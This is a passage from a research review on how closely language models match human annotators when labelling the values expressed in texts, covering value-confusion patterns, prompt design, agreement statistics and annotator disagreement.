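When a model does reverse a judgment, the error can be serious. One article describes Teresa, who had to act as a second mother because her own mother drank and her father did nothing about it. In the reference label, the father goes against being responsible. Without training, Llama labelled him as responsible, loving and helpful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's general expectations of fathers. After training, its label matched the reference exactly.

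Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction right but added that the father went against being loving, being helpful and keeping his family secure. These additions count as errors, but Teresa says her father wasn't approachable and did nothing for the family, so at least "helpful" seems fair. Some of the low scores therefore probably come from reference labels that leave out defensible values.

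## How closely large language models match human judges

A general-purpose language model can judge values without training on labelled examples. It needs only a prompt with the text, a list of values and an instruction. This makes it easy to use with a new list or a new kind of text, but the wording of the prompt affects the result.

### What the prompt asks for

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, a July 2026 study of short Russian texts, gives the model the names of the ten Schwartz values and asks for the three that each text expresses most clearly, in order. The prompt includes no definitions or examples, so it doesn't mention, for instance, that universalism covers the protection of nature. The people who labelled the same texts had a guide with both.

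The wording of a prompt's definitions can affect a model's answers more than the role the prompt assigns. Rakshit and colleagues used 12 versions of a prompt to ask GPT-4o-mini which values it would encourage in 50 scenarios. They measured how often an answer (encourage, neutral or discourage) matched the most common answer for that scenario and value. The rate was 92% to 93% for every role, but it was 98% for definitions that described observable advice and 92% for textbook definitions. The researchers still chose the textbook definitions because phrases like "I recommend" in the others might bias the answers. When they also counted differences in strength, overall agreement fell from 92% to 85%, so the prompts changed the strength of the model's answers more often than the direction.

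A "none" option matters because many texts express no value. While building the Russian test set, the researchers let GPT-4.1-mini answer "none", which it did for about 19% of 43,165 texts. Without that option, the model would have had to assign a value to those texts too. Yeste and Rosso include the option for political sentences, about half of which have no value label.

A prompt can also ask a model for one value or several. A model limited to one leaves out any second value that applies, as happened with GPT-4o's entry in ValueEval'24, but a model allowed to choose several can list too many.

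Some rating scales distinguish opposing a value from being unrelated to it, and others don't. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), GPT-4o-mini chooses among five labels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a scale from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept"). If a response advises someone to abandon a sick parent, benevolence gets "strongly opposes" on the first scale. On the second, it probably gets a 1, the same as the protection of nature, which is unrelated to the advice.

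### A thousand Russian texts

The Russian test set has 100 texts for each of the ten values. The researchers ran 21 models and excluded one from the main analysis because only 58% of its answers were usable. The other 20 matched the reference label with their first choice 68.3% of the time and included it in their first three choices 89.2% of the time. Random guessing would score 10% and 30%. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right on its first choice, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 80.6% and Ministral-3-14B with 79.7%.

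In many of the errors, the model ranked the correct value second or third. This happened in 87.5% of errors where the model chose a neighbour of the correct value on Schwartz's circle, and in 47.2% of other errors.

A single person's choice matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, so the average model did worse than a person and the best model did better. But this comparison favours the models in one respect, because two other models chose the reference labels. For 50 of the texts, neither of the two people picked the reference label, yet the published accuracies imply that the 20 models picked it about 53% of the time. The models evidently share some tendencies with the two that chose the labels.

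Doubtful labels don't explain most of the errors, though. Average accuracy was only 70.6% even on the 611 texts where both people and the two labelling models agreed on the reference label.

### Confusions that run one way

Some pairs of values are hard to tell apart in both directions, while others produce errors mostly in one direction:

| Reference label | Models' wrong choice | How often | The reverse error |
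| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

A model that overuses the label "benevolence" would produce some of these errors whatever the text was about. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers 10,000 times, keeping fixed how often the model was wrong on each value and how often it wrongly chose each label. Confusions between neighbouring values made up 50.9% of the real errors but 24.4% of the shuffled ones. Across the models as a group, eight confusions, including all those in the first column of rates, were more common than in the shuffled data.

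The researchers also read the 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same common error. In 23 of them, the models treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. For example, "everyone in the district should be able to see a doctor" appeals to universalism, but a model that focuses on the doctor's care might choose benevolence. In another 11, the models replaced a rule with the safety it brings, so they might read an appeal to obey the seat belt law as an appeal to security.

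Models vary widely in how often they make these errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common errors much less often. Models from the same family didn't make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families, so testing one model reveals little about the errors of others in its family.

Combining models can help because they make different errors. Yeste and Rosso found that small prompted models did worse than trained ones on the ValueEval'24 sentences, but a combination of both reached an F1 of 0.353 on the self-protection values, compared with 0.321 for a trained model alone.

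One-way errors are particularly harmful when someone adds up many labels to describe a person or an organisation. Suppose a charity publishes 100 texts that appeal to universalism and 100 that appeal to benevolence. If the models made only the two errors in the first row of the table, they would count about 73 texts for universalism (100 − 29.5 + 2.9) and 127 for benevolence. The charity would seem to care far more about people close to it than about everyone else. With 100 texts each for stimulation and hedonism, the errors would nearly cancel, and the counts would be 96 and 104.

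Labelling more texts doesn't remove this bias. An analyst could correct for it with the error rates, but would have to measure them for the same model on the same kind of text.

Merging values into broad groups hides some errors, such as confusing universalism with benevolence, because both belong to self-transcendence. But 55.5% of the errors crossed from one broad group to another. Across all predictions, the share of openness to change (including hedonism) rose from about 30% to 35%, and the share of conservation fell from 30% to 27%.

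### How the researchers chose the texts

The 1,000 texts are much clearer than a random sample would be. The researchers started with 70,649 Russian texts. About half were on sensitive topics, and many of the rest were inappropriate messages. ValueLlama, which learned partly from GPT-4's labels in ValuePrism, gave each text a value, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 43,165 of them. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 of these, or 34%. GPT-4.1-mini answered "none" for another 19% and chose a different value for the remaining 47%.

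The researchers kept only texts on which the models agreed, then took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, with at most 60 from any one source. The final set is about 2% of the texts that both models labelled.

Accuracy may be lower on ordinary text because the selection removed texts where two models identified different values, which are likely to be the ambiguous ones. It also removed texts where GPT-4.1-mini detected no value. If a fifth of the texts in a collection express no value, a model that must always name one can be right at most 80% of the time.

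The selection was also stricter for some values than for others. The researchers chose 100 security texts from 4,136 candidates but 100 benevolence texts from only 425. The security texts should therefore be especially clear, so comparing accuracy between values is risky.

The models had no definitions, so better prompts could raise accuracy. It is hard to predict how much this would offset the effect of harder texts.

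### Presence and stance in ValueJudge

Rakshit and colleagues built ValueJudge to label the values in advice from language models. First, GPT-4.1-mini lists which of the ten values are present. Then GPT-4.1 gives each listed value a stance of +1 (encouraged), 0 (neutral) or −1 (discouraged).

Under the instructions, a value counts as present only if removing it would change the recommendation, and the model should leave out doubtful values. If it can't decide between +1 and 0, it should choose 0. Advice that merely lists options, such as talking to a manager or looking for another job, gets a 0 for achievement.

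The prompts are less clear about how to treat values that the advice overrides. In one worked example, the advice puts safety ahead of freedom, and the answer lists both security and self-direction. In another, the advice is to protect yourself even though being nice matters, and the answer lists only security. If the first step leaves out an overridden value, the second step can't mark it as opposed. None of the second step's worked examples uses −1, the label for advice that goes against a value.

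Two people independently labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o, and their agreement on presence and stance together had a kappa of 0.81. For presence alone, the paper reports a kappa of 0.75 in its main text and 0.81 in its appendix.

Agreement between ValueJudge and people was lower, at a kappa of about 0.62. The researchers reached this level after several rounds of comparing the model's labels with people's and revising the definitions of the values. If they used the same texts for the revisions and the final score, 0.62 is probably too high, because they would have fitted the definitions to the particular disagreements in those texts.

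The paper doesn't state which texts guided the revision, so it is unclear whether the 0.62 comes from a separate test. The main text reports that figure for a sample of 240 annotated texts, the same number that the two people labelled. The appendix instead describes 160 texts from GPT-4o-mini, for which two people agreed on a joint set of labels. It discusses the 240 texts under calibration, which suggests that the 160 were a separate test. Even if they were, the 160 texts come from only 50 scenarios and include individual steps of the model's reasoning, so many of them overlap in content.

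The kappa also mixes presence with stance, and presence can dominate. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of a text and a value. They mark the value as absent in 80 pairs, +1 in 16, 0 in 2 and −1 in 2. A judge that detects every value perfectly but always answers +1 would agree with them on 96 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20, or 0.672, so

kappa = (0.96 − 0.672) / (1 − 0.672) ≈ 0.88

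This judge never recognises that advice goes against a value, yet it scores higher than both 0.62 and 0.81.

### Ratings on a six-point scale

In November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of value presence with people's. The model had rated the presence of each of the 19 Schwartz values in responses to requests for advice. Fifty-one people then rated ten responses each, on three values that a separate classifier had labeled relevant to the scenario and three that it had labeled irrelevant. Across the 3,060 pairs of ratings, the correlation was 0.48. It was 0.44 for ordinary responses and 0.51 for responses tailored to a person's values.

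A correlation of 0.48 means the model's ratings account for about 23% of the variation in people's ratings. The study's design probably raised the correlation, because the classifier had marked half of the values as irrelevant. A rater can get a positive correlation just by scoring the irrelevant values lower, without distinguishing well among the relevant ones.

The wording of the scales also differed. The model rated how much a response is "like" a value, while people rated how much it emphasises the value. A response that argues at length against following a family custom emphasises tradition but isn't much like it, so a person and the model could understand the response the same way and still rate it very differently.

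People also saw more values in the responses than the classifier did. They rated the values it labeled irrelevant about 3.2 on average, between "a little emphasis" and "some emphasis", so that label was too strong. They gave the relevant values that the tailored responses didn't target a higher average of 4.0, which matches the classifier's ordering of the two groups.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call the agreement substantial, given that people agree only moderately with each other about values. They don't report how well people agreed in this study, so there is no direct benchmark for the 0.48. In a separate study in the same paper, weighted kappa was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between a person and a GPT-4o judge. Raters in that study judged whether a response's reasons support its recommendation, which is a question about logic rather than values.

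### Doing better than the average annotator

Some studies find that a model labels values better than a typical person does. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news excerpts. The models judged whether each of five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, was present in each text. They typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19% of the foundations that were present, while people missed 53%. When a foundation was absent, the models wrongly reported it 16% of the time, compared with 10% for people.

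Skorski and Landowska had no known correct labels, so they used a statistical model that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. They included the language model as one more annotator, which means its own labels affect the estimates used to score it. This effect matters most for the news excerpts. They had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so a language model that labels every excerpt supplies over 40% of the labels. The effect doesn't explain the whole result, because the models did about as well on the tweets and Reddit comments, which had more than three human annotations each.

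*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar advantage on 4,503 of the posts on X that Epstein and colleagues collected. The typical error (the root of the mean squared difference from the consensus) was 1.45 for a model and 1.74 for an individual annotator. But this measure favors cautious ratings. Suppose the consensus for three posts is 1, 2 and 3. A person who rates them 0, 3 and 5 puts them in the right order but has an error of 1.41, while a model that rates every post 2 has an error of only 0.82, even though its ratings don't distinguish between the posts.

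### Tests of newer models

Newer models often reach the same verdict as people but give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. For some scenarios, anyone who judged an action wrong also chose which of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness or gratitude, explained why.

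The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number of shared principles by the number that appear in either list. If a person chooses harm and respect and a model chooses harm, justice and truthfulness, the overlap is 1/4. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, where the models included four weaker open ones. Among the three leading models, it was 0.69. Agreement among three such models about which values are relevant is therefore weak evidence that people would agree too.

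Models also have trouble recognising when values are evenly balanced. Lee and colleagues described characters who care equally about the reasons for and against an action, and asked whether each character would find it acceptable. The correct answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave this answer 24% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave it 51% of the time. When the character put one side first, both models were right about 95% of the time. In some wrong answers, other models wrote that the character "might" accept the action and then gave a firm yes or no. Recognising a mixed valence is a similar problem, although this test is about a character's verdict and not about a single value.

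*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) covers a related task in which models and people could answer "hard to say". For most models, the most common disagreement was that the model answered "hard to say" when a person chose a side. For GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was that the model chose the opposite side from the person. Every model agreed with people more when it labelled items in pairs than when it labelled them separately, so the measured agreement depends partly on the format.

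These are among the newest models with results on any related task. The tests with direct questions about values in a text mostly use older or smaller models. ValueJudge runs on GPT-4.1 and the November 2026 ratings come from GPT-4o-mini, so a current frontier model might do considerably better.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table shows the main results next to the closest available figure for people. The last row comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 rated 100 responses from other models on a scale from 1 (strongly rejects limiting a right) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

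| Source | Measure | Models | People | Tests direction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | Accuracy, one of ten values | 68% (best 86%) | 78% | No |
| Skorski and Landowska | Balanced accuracy, five foundations | 82% | 69% | No |
| Yeste and Rosso | Macro F1, 19 values | 0.17–0.24 | – | No |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Correlation of ratings | 0.48 | – | No |
| Machidon and colleagues | Overlap of principles | 0.35 | 0.42 | No |
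| Rakshit and colleagues | Kappa, presence and stance | 0.62 | 0.81 | Only together with presence |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Same score out of five | 80% and 62% | 56% | Yes |

The models in the second row are not necessarily much better than those in the third, because the two rows use different measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of present values that a model finds and the share of absent values that it correctly leaves out. Unlike F1, it doesn't fall when values are rare. With the error rates that Skorski and Landowska report, a model would have an F1 of only 0.23 on a value that appears in 3% of sentences, the average in the ValueEval'24 data.

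The reference labels also differ. A model's score can depend on whether it is compared with one person's labels, a consensus, or labels from other models.

Most of these studies don't test whether a model can tell if an action supports or opposes a value. Skorski and Landowska's prompt combines each moral foundation with its violation, so Claude marked authority as present in a post that suggests removing a dictator. Machidon and colleagues asked for principles only after someone had judged an action wrong, so every principle counted against the action.

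The human rights test best isolates whether a model can tell support from opposition. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one person on 80% of responses and as the other on 62%, while the two people matched each other on 56%. The model was within one point of each person at least 97% of the time, so it rarely mistook rejection for endorsement. However, every response concerned a limit on a right, so the model never had to decide whether a value was relevant.

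The survey questions that Howard and colleagues used provide similar evidence for newer models, but those questions were written to be clear. A stricter test would use ordinary descriptions of actions, score direction only for values that people consider relevant, and include enough opposed and mixed cases that a model couldn't do well by always answering "supports".

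## Why annotators disagree and how models can represent it

People often name different values for the same text, which limits how closely any model can match their labels. Dataset makers can either settle on one label per text or keep each person's label and train a model to predict the disagreement.

### Agreement in the ValueEval data

Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for the 2023 edition of ValueEval, and Kiesel and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49. This is low, given the convention that even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.67. The annotators for the 2024 edition were value scholars with training for the task, but their alpha was only slightly higher, at 0.55. Kiesel and colleagues also give a figure for each language:

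| Language | Alpha | Sentences with a value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greek | 0.70 | 62% |
| French | 0.69 | 30% |
| Italian | 0.61 | 63% |
| Hebrew | 0.56 | 86% |
| Bulgarian | 0.50 | 64% |
| Turkish | 0.46 | 47% |
| Dutch | 0.41 | 37% |
| English | 0.41 | 31% |
| German | 0.37 | 53% |

Only the Greek and French teams reached an alpha of 0.67. The French and English teams marked a value in about the same share of sentences but had very different alphas, so how often annotators found a value doesn't explain the differences. The texts may have differed in difficulty, and a different leader trained each team's annotators.

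Each team annotated its own texts, so these figures measure agreement within a team. They can't show whether the Hebrew annotators, who marked values most often, would have found as many in the French texts.

The alphas measure agreement before the discussions that produced the final labels. Kiesel and colleagues consider this initial agreement sufficient and write that the discussions improved the labels further. That is plausible, because discussion catches careless mistakes. But the final labels have no agreement figure. To get one, a second team would have to label the same sentences and discuss them to reach its own final labels.

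### Two readings of one argument

Annotators can disagree even when they work carefully. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2023 data, an argument that favours a multi-party political system because it would bring new ideas to the fore. One annotator labelled it with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security.

The annotators gave no reasons, but the paper suggests some. A multi-party system can give everyone an equal opportunity to take part, which reflects universalism. It may also solve problems more effectively than a single party could, which would be an achievement and make citizens more secure. Both readings add a reason why new ideas are good, which the argument itself doesn't give. A third reader might stay closer to the wording and choose "self-direction: thought", which covers the freedom to develop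 one's own ideas.

All three answers are defensible, so a model that gives one of them will lose points if the reference label happens to be another.

### People who disagree with GPT-4's lists

Sorensen and colleagues studied disagreement about ValuePrism by showing 612 people the values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had listed for 100 situations. They recruited through a service that can target participants by demographic group, and tried to include marginalised groups. They collected 31,000 answers on 683 entries, or about 45 per entry.

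On average, participants agreed with 81% of the entries. Individual workers in the quality check had accepted 97%, but they only judged whether someone could reasonably hold the view, while these participants said whether they held it themselves.

Even 81% may overstate how much people share GPT-4's judgments, because many of the entries are hedged. For the situation "Firing Mike", GPT-4 listed a duty to uphold company policies and explained that, if Mike had violated them, management would have a duty to act, which might include firing him. Every participant who saw this entry agreed with it. They could agree without deciding whether Mike should be fired, since the description doesn't mention what he did.

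A "no" is also hard to interpret. About 82% agreed that giving food or shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851 shows compassion. The other 18% may have found compassion irrelevant, thought that it counts against helping, or disliked the explanation. Each person answered one question about the whole entry, so the answers can't be used to separate disagreement about relevance from disagreement about valence.

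Participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, compared with 0.35% in the quality check, partly because this study asked everyone directly. Sorensen and colleagues counted every answer with any content, and many were just "Yes" or a phrase such as "do what is correct", which doesn't name a value, right or duty. The 30% therefore overestimates how often GPT-4 missed a specific value, and the 0.35% almost certainly underestimates it. Sorensen and colleagues also think these answers show a weakness in their framework, since not every moral view fits into a list of values, rights and duties.

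### No difference between groups on average

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether agreement or missing perspectives varied with demographic background. They tested eight characteristics against both outcomes using two kinds of analysis, for a total of 32 tests. Two tests had p-values below the usual 5% threshold. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight people were less likely (p = 0.029).

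If there were no real differences, an average of 1.6 of the 32 tests (32 × 0.05) would fall below the threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, and neither result is close to that.

The study found no reliable difference between the groups, but this does not show that they agree. Some groups were small, with 34 Hispanic participants and 9 who were non-binary or chose another gender, so the study could have detected only a large difference. All the participants lived in the United States.

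The averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose a list has ten entries, and conservatives reject only the one about equality while liberals reject only the one about loyalty. Both groups accept 90% of the list, so a test of the averages finds no difference, even though they disagree about two entries. Sorensen and colleagues found a few entries that one political group accepted much more often than the other. Because GPT-4 chose all the entries, the study can't show whether different groups would have written different lists.

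### Ratings of posts on X

Epstein and colleagues asked people to rate the values in posts themselves instead of approving a list. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 people in the United States, used GPT-4o to remove incomprehensible or explicit ones, and oversampled posts likely to express rare values. A separate group of 1,079 people then rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. Each annotation rates all 19 Schwartz values from 0 to 6, and the typical post has six annotations.

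The raters first judged broad groups of values, then rated the narrower values only in the groups they had marked as present. This saves time, but it can magnify disagreement. A rater who sees no conservation in a post does not rate security, tradition or conformity, so one different answer about a broad group can change several of the narrower ratings.

For each post, the researchers ranked the values by one person's ratings and correlated this ranking with others:

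| Compared with one person's ranking | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with personal calibration | 0.334 |

The fine-tuned model agrees with a person about as well as the average of eight or more other people does, because it learned from average ratings. An average contains fewer slips and personal quirks than one person's ratings, so it usually predicts another person's ratings better.

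Epstein and colleagues warn that these correlations understate agreement. Most ratings are 0, so a small difference can change the ranking a lot. If two people each give a 1 to a single value and 0 to the other 18, but choose different values, their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06, even though they gave the same rating to 17 of the 19 values. If both rate every value 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the analysis. The correlations are therefore useful for comparing the rows of the table, but 0.201 doesn't mean that people hardly agree.

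On average, one person's rating of a value differs from the mean of the others' ratings by 1.11 points on the seven-point scale. The gap is largest for caring and humility, at 1.62, and smallest for personal security, at 0.41. But people rarely saw personal security in a post, so they mostly agreed by rating it zero. They could still find it hard to agree on in the few posts where it matters.

GPT-4o's judgments of humility also differ from people's. People gave an average humility rating of 1.43 to posts in which GPT-4o had found humility and 1.35 to the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the preservation of nature, the averages were 3.08 and 0.47.

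### Seeing one's own values in a post

The raters' own values explain part of the disagreement. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value predicted whether they would see it in a post. These were both kinds of self-direction, stimulation, achievement, dominance, resources, and personal and societal security. All eight are on one side of Schwartz's circle, along with hedonism and face, which did not show the effect. None of the nine values on the other side, from tradition to universalism, showed it either.

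Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. An ambitious person may notice success in a story where someone else notices gratitude. The same people rated both themselves and the posts, so a habit of choosing high numbers could produce a similar pattern, but it would probably affect all 19 values.

Political differences appeared too, with Republicans more likely to see six of the values, including hedonism, humility and nature. This is consistent with the null result for ValuePrism, because those tests compared average agreement over all entries and could not detect differences on single values.

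### Calibrating a model to one reader

If people differ in systematic ways, a model can learn how a particular person reads. Epstein and colleagues did this with 25 questions:

1. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values. This gives 570 pairs of a post and a value, each with 51 ratings.
2. The researchers subtracted the average rating of each pair from the individual ratings. What remains shows how far each person is above or below the others.
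3. A principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, reduced these differences to 25 patterns that cover 86% of their variation.
4. For each pattern, the researchers took the pair that weighed most heavily in it and turned it into a question about how far the post reflects the value.
5. All 1,079 people in the main study answered the 25 questions.
6. For each value, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts a person's rating of a post from the fine-tuned model's ratings and the person's 25 answers.

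One post, "getting the nice plates out for the holidays", appears in two questions, one about novelty and one about pleasure. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a hedonism score of 2 to another post, about a family dinner. The random forest might raise this score to 3 for someone who saw a lot of pleasure in the first post and lower it to 1 for someone who saw none.

With 51 readers, there can be at most 50 independent patterns of difference. It took half of them to cover 86% of the variation, so readers don't seem to fall into a few distinct types.

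Most of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from learning annotators' average reading, which raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294. Calibration to individual annotators then raised it to 0.334.

The gain may be smaller for new users. The researchers tested the model on new posts, but the people who rated them had also rated posts in the training data. Twenty-five answers on a seven-point scale are nearly enough to identify a person, so the random forest could learn the habits of individual participants instead of a general link between answers and ratings. Testing it on people who are not in the training data would show which it learned.

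The questions also don't cover all the values. The procedure chose the pairs that divided the 51 people most clearly, and none of them concerns humility, one of the two values people disagreed about most. The model still adjusts its humility ratings more than those for any other value, presumably using answers about other values.

### Predicting whether people will disagree

Sometimes it is enough to know that people will disagree about a text, without knowing what each person will say. The moderator of a public debate could then ask participants what they mean, and someone making a dataset could collect more labels for that text.

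Homayounirad and colleagues compared two ways of predicting this on the 2023 arguments. The indirect way is to predict each annotator's labels and check whether the predictions differ. The direct way is to train a model on the question itself, which is whether the annotators disagreed about this value in this argument. Here are the best results for each:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
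| Indirect, with one model per annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Direct, with BERT | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Direct, with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Homayounirad and colleagues attribute the direct method's lead to its simpler and more focused task. A further reason is that the indirect method throws away uncertainty. Suppose each of four annotators has a 30% chance of marking achievement in an argument. The best guess for each one is "no", so the indirect method predicts four matching labels and no disagreement. If their choices are independent, however, the chance that they disagree is

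1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.75

The direct method can learn that arguments like this one usually cause a dispute. The indirect method could perform somewhat closer to the direct method if it used the probabilities instead of the yes-or-no predictions.

The comparison isn't entirely even, though. The researchers gave the direct models equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases by adding paraphrases of the rarer kind. They couldn't do this for the indirect models, because a paraphrase added for one value would also change the balance for the others.

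The scores for random guessing suggest that the test data may have differed as well. A random guesser's precision equals the share of disputed cases, and here it averages 0.53. Its F1 should also rise for values that cause more disputes, but the correlation is slightly negative (−0.12). Both results are consistent with test data balanced between disputed and undisputed cases. If the indirect models were tested on the original, less balanced data, they may not be worse than chance. With 25% of cases disputed, for example, random guessing would have an F1 of only 0.33.

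Paraphrases could also have helped the direct models. The Llama version did best on the values with the fewest disputes (rank correlation −0.97), which needed the most paraphrases. If versions of the same sentence ended up in both the training and the test data, part of the 0.80 would come from recognising near-copies.

The study also covers only the eight most common values and the four annotators, out of 39, who had labelled the most arguments in common. A value counts as disputed if even one of the four differs from the rest, so one annotator's mistake is enough. It would be useful to test whether a model trained on these four people can predict disputes among four others.

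Agreement was substantial for "benevolence: dependability" but only fair for achievement, societal security and "universalism: concern". Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that achievement divides people because it depends on personal goals, whereas universalism relies on widely shared principles. The kappa scores don't clearly support this, since agreement was only fair for both values. But annotators chose universalism least often of the eight values, and kappa can be low for a rarely chosen value even when annotators seldom disagree about it.

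### Four sources of disagreement

An agreement figure counts all disagreements alike, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

Some disagreements are errors. A crowdworker may overlook that an argument is against its conclusion, or click on the wrong value late in a long session. Asking the same person again would reveal many of these errors, but alpha and the correlations above compare different people, so they don't measure how common they are.

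Other disagreements come from unclear boundaries between categories. One argument in the 2023 data opposes giving to the poor in secret, because open giving teaches others to help. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report its final labels as "benevolence: caring" and "universalism: concern". By Schwartz's definitions, caring is about people close to oneself, so helping the poor in general belongs to universalism. But the crowdworkers chose from 54 narrower values, and the list places "be helpful" under caring, so a worker who reasonably picked "be helpful" also picked caring, perhaps without intending to. A written rule could resolve cases like this.

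Missing facts cause disagreement when people fill them in differently. When asked whether fairness supports firing Mike, one participant may imagine that he stole from the company, and another that he was late twice. Their answers may then differ because they are judging different situations, and one more sentence in the description could resolve the disagreement.

The remaining disagreements come from different readings of the text or the value. Epstein and colleagues describe a post that warned of a strong solar storm. One participant saw caring and universal concern in it, because the author was sharing useful information. Another thought of the northern lights and how small people are beside nature, and saw humility and a love of nature. Both had the same facts and neither made a mistake, but the first judged the act of posting and the second judged the event in the post.

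A definition can also allow both answers. All raters of the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" found universal concern in it and none found tradition, but they were split on humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance. Others saw little or no humility in it, perhaps because they think of humility as modesty about oneself. More careful annotators would not end this disagreement. The project could add a rule that humility includes doubt about one's own judgment, but it would then be deciding what the label means.

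Existing figures don't show how much each source contributes to disagreement. Epstein and colleagues trained their participants and excluded those who did badly on four practice posts, so misunderstood instructions are probably not the main cause there, although participants needed only two correct answers to continue. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes real differences of view with noise. They point to two remedies from earlier work: letting annotators discuss their answers, or checking whether the reasons they give are valid. Both would cost more but would help separate mistakes from defensible readings.

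### Disagreement about valence

Most of these studies measure only whether people find the same values in a text. Annotators for the 2023 ValueEval task judged whether an argument resorts to a value, so the task's alpha measures agreement only on whether a value is present. The results of Homayounirad and colleagues cover only presence too. The 2024 annotators also chose between attained and constrained, but the published alphas don't include a separate figure for that choice.

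Epstein and colleagues asked how much a post reflects a value, and told GPT-4o that a post could reflect a value by supporting or opposing it. One of the 25 questions is about personal security in a news report of an arrest after an ice hockey player's death. A rater might choose a high number because the report is about a threat to safety, or a low one because nobody in it is trying to protect safety. Two raters may therefore agree that the death was bad for safety but give very different ratings.

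Conversely, annotators can agree perfectly on a value's presence but no better than chance on its valence. Suppose ten people judge whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and all ten mark freedom of movement as relevant. Five think the ban opposes this value because drivers lose access, and five think the ban supports it because pedestrians and cyclists gain space.

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) treats the labels "supports", "opposes" and "either" in ValuePrism as subjective judgments and trains a model to predict them for different groups of values. GPT-4 wrote all of these labels. When a situation has conflicting labels, they belong to different values, such as honesty opposing a lie and a friend's well-being supporting it. A model that predicts them well has learned how GPT-4 judges different values, so it doesn't show how people disagree about the same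 value.

Most of the available human data on valence comes from people approving a label they were shown. To measure disagreement properly, researchers would have to show many people an action and a value and ask them to choose "supports", "opposes", "either" or "irrelevant" without suggesting a label.

### One label or many

The argument for a single consolidated label is that some tasks require annotators to apply the same definitions. ValueEval takes its definitions from a psychological theory, so an annotator who misunderstands the definition of humility is making a mistake, which a discussion led by an expert can correct. Political scientists who compare the manifestos of two parties also need the same rule for both, or differences between annotators will look like differences between parties.

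Combining labels also removes noise, even when annotators don't discuss them. Epstein and colleagues found that the average of several people's ratings predicted an individual's ratings better than another individual's ratings did.

One reason to keep individual labels is that a single label hides how divided the annotators were. Under majority vote, a value that 51% of annotators see gets the same label as one that all of them see. A model trained on these labels can't learn the difference, and it is penalized for giving the minority answer even when nearly half the annotators chose it.

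Individual labels allow a model to learn the share of people who would mark a value. If q is this share and p is the model's predicted probability, the usual training loss is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. If 40% of people see humility in a post, the model does best by predicting 0.4. With a majority label, q becomes 0, and training pushes the prediction towards 0 as well. Nobody has to calculate the share beforehand, because training on each person's label separately has the same effect. A reader should interpret such a 0.4 differently from the probabilities that Kaleido gives, which reflect how GPT-4 tends to answer.

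Parappan and Henao provide some evidence that this matters in practice. One of their datasets contains 990 conversations with chatbots, each rated safe, unsafe or unsure by 60 people. They measured how close a model's predictions came to the answers of people outside the majority, with 1 as the best score. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.58. One that learned from every annotator's labels scored 0.63, and their own method, which groups people by characteristics such as age and gender, scored 0.68. About half of the gain therefore came from keeping every annotator's labels. The ratings concern safety, but the same approach could work for judgments about values.

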